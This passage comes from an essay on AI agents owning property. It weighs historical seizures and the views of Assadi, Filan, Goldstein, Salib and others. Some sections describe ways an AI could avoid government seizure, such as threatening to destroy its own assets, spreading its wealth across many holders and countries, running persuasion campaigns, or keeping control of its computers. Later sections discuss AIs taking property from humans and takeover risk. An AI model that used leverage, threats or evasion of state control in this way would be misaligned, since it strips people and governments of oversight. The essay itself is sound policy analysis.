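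Capital is also hard to move today because factories need skilled workers nearby. Automated factories could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

Governments can still pressure tax havens into cooperating. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because havens have small economies, which is because they have few people. In an automated economy, a haven could attract so much capital that its economy outgrew those of the countries trying to punish it.

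Land and minerals can't move, so taxing them avoids this problem. But they account for only about 5% of the world's income, and a tax on them can't raise more than that. A government that taxed the sites of data centres but not the machines would collect very little of an AI agent's wealth.

So immobility protects a government's revenue much less than it first seems to. A government can confiscate everything already in the country, but only once, because by the time it wants to do so again, the old chips are nearly worthless and the new ones are in another country. Taxes have to work every year, which requires other governments to cooperate.

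### Would property survive at all?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, answered the essay in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). He argues that if AI can do everything, then everybody can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. This argument holds only if the owners share, because people with no income can't buy even cheap goods, and most people would depend on taxes on the owners or gifts from them.

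Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI still obeying today's property laws, and he expects ideas about property to change a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, likewise objects in *Dos Capital* (2026) that the essay assumes human control and secure property. This second objection is the stronger one. If property law changes that much, the expropriation of large fortunes, which Trammell and Patel don't count on, becomes more likely, but if humans have lost control, they can't tax anyone.

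A reader's comment under the essay goes further and predicts that humans' share of capital will fall to roughly zero. The reader argues that rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital, which AIs will understand sooner than human investors do. This prediction requires AIs to own capital, or to control it so completely that the legal owner hardly matters.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that early fortunes will last. They compare the fear that they will to Karl Marx's expectation that industrial capital would become ever more concentrated, and note that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Market forces were a large part of the reason, but a court also broke up Standard Oil, so the example suggests that political checks matter as well as economic ones. Goldstein and Salib also say that human work may keep its value longer than people expect, partly because some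 customers will prefer it.

Goldstein and Salib also address the worry that a government funded by taxes on AI may stop caring about its citizens, as some oil states have. They reply that in those states the government owns the oil and needs few people to sell it. A government that taxes AI still depends on the citizens who own the AI, and who could refuse to pay.

But if AI agents own themselves, the government would depend on their taxes to pay for pensions and schools. Any minister who proposed confiscating their wealth would have to explain how to fund those services the following year. The Song dynasty, in a similar position with its monasteries, took some of their land but mostly kept collecting fees from them.

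## Whether AI agents could escape seizure

Suppose the law let AI agents own property, some of them grew rich, and a government then decided to take their money. A monastery could bribe someone at court, appeal to the pope or hide its silver. An AI agent might have better defenses. Its business might be worth little without it, and other owners might oppose the seizure for fear of being next. Its wealth might also be spread across too many owners for the government to catch them all, or the people who wanted the wealth might have lost the power to take it.

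### A business that fails without its owner

Abbey land yielded rent whoever owned it, but an AI-run firm might earn less after a seizure. Suppose an AI agent runs a drug-design company that makes $100 million a year and pays $30 million of it in tax. If officials seize the company and can make only $10 million a year from it, the state loses $30 million a year in tax to gain $10 million. The same arithmetic applied to the oilfields.

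An agent could also threaten to wreck its own assets. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, raised this possibility on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He was discussing weak AIs that expect stronger ones to rob them, and pointed out that a computer is much easier to break than a field. Filan replied that people may protect computers better as they become more valuable. If a government expected to make $60 million a year from the intact company but saw a 50% chance that it would be wrecked, the seizure would be worth $30 million a year on average, no more than the tax. But an agent that made such threats would frighten people, and fear is the one thing that even Salib and Goldstein expect would make humans cancel AI rights.

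This protection also lasts only until another system can do the job. Algeria needed years to replace its foreign oil engineers, but a government might rent a substitute AI the same day. If profits under the substitute were 90% of what they had been, the seizure would bring in $90 million a year instead of $30 million. Vernon's obsolescing bargain could then unfold in months.

Being indispensable protects an agent's savings even less. Assadi thinks AIs should be able to own shares, land and bonds, all of which earn income without the owner working. An agent that puts its profits into government bonds is easier to rob the richer it gets, because the government can stop paying. The self-limiting claim is about accumulated wealth, which being indispensable protects least.

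### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Assadi argues that owners have a selfish reason to defend each other. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war over it. Each of the other Americans would gain about $3,000. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would then wonder who was next. People would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy, even for those who kept their property.

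His historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In the interview he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The policy didn't cause all of this decline, because Russia was also fighting a civil war just after losing a world war. And since the Bolsheviks targeted nearly everybody's property, the collapse is weak evidence of what happens when a government seizes only one group's property.

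Assadi mainly wants to stop AIs from robbing humans, but if he is right, the same fear should protect AIs that own property from humans. How strongly it protects them depends on how much risk other owners see to their own property. Suppose AI agents own $1 trillion in a country where everyone else owns $100 trillion, and investors discount future income at 5% a year. If the state seizes the agents' property and investors see no extra risk to other property, the other owners lose nothing. If investors see an extra 0.05% risk of confiscation each year, other property loses about 1% of its value, so its owners lose as much as the state gains. An extra risk of 0.1% would cost them about $2 trillion, and they would have good reason to fight the seizure.

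Governments that seized property have often convinced other owners that theirs was safe. In August 1789 the French Assembly declared property "inviolable and sacred", and ten weeks later it took the Church's property. Thouret's distinction between individuals and corporations let a landowner vote for the seizure without feeling that he was endangering his own estate. After Henry VIII seized the monasteries, the gentry went on buying land, and the former monastic parishes later prospered.

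Sometimes the other owners were wrong to feel safe. The abbé Maury had warned that the people would soon question everybody else's title, and within a few years the revolutionaries were selling the estates of nobles who had fled. Some governments expropriated foreign firms repeatedly in the 1960s and 1970s, so a firm that saw one of them take a neighbour's property was right to worry. We can't tell from these cases how many seizures fear prevented, because rulers seldom recorded the seizures they decided against.

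Assadi imagines AIs recalling Martin Niemöller's lines about the people the Nazis came for first, but those lines fit his argument poorly. They are a confession that people like Niemöller did not defend the first victims. Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime only when it went after Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. A law against AI property would also draw a clearer line than Thouret's, because no human voter can turn into an AI.

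The line between AI and human property would be harder to draw if humans owned shares in AI-run companies and AI agents owned shares in ordinary ones. Confiscating AI property would then harm pension funds too. Assadi wants AIs inside the existing property system partly for this reason, since he thinks AIs would come to depend on it.

### Assadi's replies

Filan pressed Assadi on whether powerful AIs could instead agree to spare everyone who still does useful work and take the property of everyone who doesn't. Assadi answered that each generation of AIs will expect better ones to replace it, after which it will live on its savings just as humans would, so no AI should want a rule that idle owners lose everything.

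Filan then imagined AIs that could never become obsolete and did 60% of all work, while weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought that if the strong AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones would be frightened into striking or demanding higher wages. Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which makes conquest more tempting than it is among humans. Assadi replied that an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so the strong AIs would have to build new ones.

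Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one AI seizing something gives the others less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs each had an independent 0.5% chance of seizing something, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. Assadi agreed that such a chain reaction "could happen", though he hoped that AIs would police each other.

These replies apply better to AI owners than to human voters. A human will never be an obsolete AI agent living on its savings, so voters have less reason than AIs to protect such agents. Voters might still worry about a rule against idle owners, since most of them hope to retire.

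Assadi makes a larger concession, that partial seizures can be economically rational. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which Assadi says would have let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land. They would have given up the rest in partly forced sales. Assadi accepts that this plan was rational in this sense, though he doesn't call it just. Andrew Jackson later took all the land of the Cherokees and other tribes and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks Jackson's policy was irrational as well as unjust, because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers and made later wars more costly.

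If governments can profit from partial seizures, much of the historical check on growing wealth remains even when other owners fear being next. Partial seizures about once a generation can cancel a holder's growth advantage, and other owners might tolerate them, particularly if the government called each one a one-off tax.

### A thousand small owners

AI agents might also avoid attention by staying small. Suppose 1,000 agents hold $10 million each, instead of one agent holding $10 billion, and each faces a 1% risk of losing everything in any given year. The outcome over 50 years depends on whether the agents lose their money independently or all at once.

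| Source of the 1% risk | Average number left | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| Separate seizures of each holder | 605 | Practically zero |
| Half separate seizures, half one law against all | 606 | 22% |
| One law against all of them | 605 | 39% |

The average number left is almost the same in every row. If the seizures are separate, the number left will almost certainly be between 570 and 640. If a single law could take everything, either all 1,000 will be left or none will.

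Separate seizures do little to limit the group's wealth. If the survivors' wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than the economy, after 50 years they will together hold about 1.6 times the group's original share, even though about 395 agents will have lost everything. A single large owner facing the same risk would have a 39% chance of losing everything. If the risks are independent, dividing the wealth makes a total loss very unlikely, though it doesn't lower the average loss.

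Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, discuss a similar problem in preserving digital information. If a computer stores many copies of a file, the chance that random damage changes most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. They note that this holds only if the errors are independent, which is a reasonable assumption for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole machine. They think that if copies were stored all over the world, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all, and enforcing a confiscation law would be deliberate action.

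Legislators have also found it easy to write laws against a whole class of owner, as Mexico's did with the Lerdo law of 1856. AI agents would be a natural class for such a law, and many of them might be copies of the same model. If one copy committed a serious fraud, people could reasonably suspect the others of being capable of it. Monasteries, each under its own abbot, had more varied reputations.

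Spreading wealth across countries should work better. If 20 countries each had an independent 1% yearly risk of passing such a law, the chance that all 20 would do so within 50 years would be less than one in 100 million. The true chance would be much higher because governments copy each other, as Mahdavi found with oil. Still, an agent that lost its property in three countries could recover in the other 17.

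Small owners also find it hard to defend themselves, as the Ottoman waqfs did. AI agents might cooperate more easily, but Assadi doubts that they could act as one. Even perfectly rational parties may hide what they know or break their promises later. Some people expect AIs to overcome this by showing each other their code, but a neural network is hard to interpret even for the AI that runs on it. The parties to an agreement could also build a "treaty bot" together, an AI that enforces the agreement, but one of them could secretly put a back door in it. If a thousand agents learned to act together reliably, people would start to treat them as one very large owner.

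### When the state no longer needs its citizens

A seizure also needs people with the power to carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary people could lose that power slowly, without any AI trying to take it from them. In its account, states look after their citizens largely because they need people to pay taxes, staff government offices and fight wars. This need pushed many states towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow his orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

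AI could make governments everywhere less dependent on their people. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, workers would supply 60% of its revenue, and a mass refusal to pay would cripple the government. If AI did nearly all the work and workers' share fell to 5%, the government could ignore the same protest. An automated army would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance might let officials stop a demonstration before it began. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft the laws and explain them.

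If this is right, a majority of voters might want to take AI agents' wealth and be unable to do it. But voters had little to do with most of the historical seizures. Wuzong, Henry VIII and Muhammad Ali were unelected, and weaker subjects would have made their seizures easier. With automated soldiers, Henry would not have had to negotiate with the northern rebels in 1536.

The argument implies that popular coalitions would be weaker, but a ruler who acts alone may be stronger. AI agents gain protection only if the state comes to depend on those particular agents. No ruler can safely rob agents that own the systems guarding the palace and pay most of the taxes, but if the state owns those systems, a rich AI agent is about as vulnerable to seizure as an abbot was.

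Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how fast this might happen, and their closest real example is the oil states. Their remedies include restricting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenues progressively, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect restrictions to help only temporarily. The more money a restriction costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow faster than those that do.

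### Institutions nobody can bribe

An institution run by AI might have no equivalent of the abbots Henry VIII could threaten or the monks he could pension off. Finnveden and colleagues consider what would follow from artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or officials launched a coup or let one happen, and replacing those people with reliable AI systems would remove that cause of collapse.

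They also explain how such an institution could keep its purpose. It could store the original version of an AI and restart it, with no memory of later events, whenever it faced a difficult decision. Several restarted copies could receive the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Other copies could supervise the longest-running systems and reset any that had drifted from the original purpose. They think these methods could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years.

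They argue only that this is feasible, not that it will happen. They assume that engineers will have learned to make AI pursue its intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and let it defend itself. An AI agent with a large bank account in someone else's country has none of these advantages, and could lose the account even if it remained perfectly loyal to its purpose.

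Having no natural lifespan may also matter less in politics than it does for compound interest. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that dictators who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

AI that enforces commitments could help either those who want to take wealth or those who want to protect it. Rival governments could jointly design an AI to enforce a treaty imposing the worldwide capital tax that Trammell and Patel call for. Or a government could use such an AI to guarantee that it would never confiscate anything, which would solve Kuran's problem of the sultan whose promises nobody could enforce.

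### Buying friends by talking to them

Wealthy owners used to buy protection with gifts, jobs and loans to the king. AI agents might get some of that protection through persuasion, at very low cost. Kulveit and colleagues note that recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and warn that AI could find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently. They add that the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes.

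A wealthy AI agent might run a similar campaign to persuade the public not to confiscate its property. But it would have to keep persuading people for as long as it held the fortune. A politician who wanted the money, or a company that wanted a competitor's customers, could use another AI system to argue just as well for the seizure.

Rivals are the most likely members of a new coalition. Competing oilmen were the first to organise against Standard Oil, and the Hospitallers got most of the Templars' land. Assadi thinks future conflicts are more likely to involve coalitions that mix humans and AIs than to divide neatly between the two. In the interview he predicts that wars and revolutions will continue and that some owners will lose their property in them.

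Seizure could therefore continue even after humans lose control of it. If one group of AIs seized another's wealth, the victims' wealth would stop growing, as the self-limiting claim predicts. But humans might get none of it, and the AIs that took it would be richer than before.

### When the victims are human

The reverse danger is that AIs take property from humans. If machines do all the work, many humans will live on rent and dividends, much as monks did. A new owner would earn just as much from these people's land, shares and bonds, so seizing them would not reduce output. That would make humans easier to expropriate than almost any AI agent that still ran a business.

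Salib and Goldstein rely on trade between humans and AIs to keep the peace, but Assadi's argument has to work even if AIs want nothing that humans can make. He compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon has far better software, lawyers and organisation, and the man may never understand how any of it works. He still keeps his cart, because he and Amazon belong to the same legal system.

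Assadi also says that conquerors have taken everything less often than people think. The Spanish gave the Aztec royal family noble titles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands under the British until 1948. In the interview he tells how an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture.

Tasmania is the case that worries Assadi most. After the sea cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, its small population lost many of its tools and skills. When British settlers arrived around 1800, they found no authority they could bargain with. They killed many of the islanders and moved the survivors to a penal settlement, where nearly all of them died. Assadi stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He hopes AIs will join our property system while they still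 need it.

Filan asked why AIs should treat us any better than we treat pigs. Assadi replied that pigs can't understand a contract and don't respect anyone else's life or property, whereas humans could keep their side of a bargain. He added that most people have never considered that they might need to set a good example for AIs. Filan observed that people who work on AI risk have considered it, and most of them still aren't vegetarians. If even they don't change their behaviour to set a precedent, AIs seem less likely to do so.

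The argument fails if one AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else combined, since it would have nobody to fear. Assadi sees a 5–10% chance of explosive progress in AI software that could produce such a gap, because he thinks progress would soon stall without new chips and data. He puts the overall risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are one person's guesses, and his employer benefits from faster AI development.

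AIs could also price humans out of the economy without violating their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford the basics. If AIs could vote, they could speed this up by voting for higher land taxes.

### If property law itself fails

All of this assumes that courts and title deeds still have some force. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that people will trade their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and blames it on "a huge lack of imagination for the future". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital* that the heavy wealth taxes Trammell and Patel want are themselves a mild failure to respect private property.

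Property in the modern sense is fairly recent. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherer bands made hunters hand over their kills to the group. They ridiculed or shunned a man who kept too much, and occasionally killed him. No one could build a fortune under those rules. The bands could enforce them because everyone could see the meat and because even the best hunter was vulnerable while he slept.

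An AI agent might be much less vulnerable than that hunter. If property law broke down, its shares and bonds could become worthless like everyone else's, but it might still control the computers it runs on and the factories it manages. A government can confiscate a data centre with a court order only if whoever operates it obeys.
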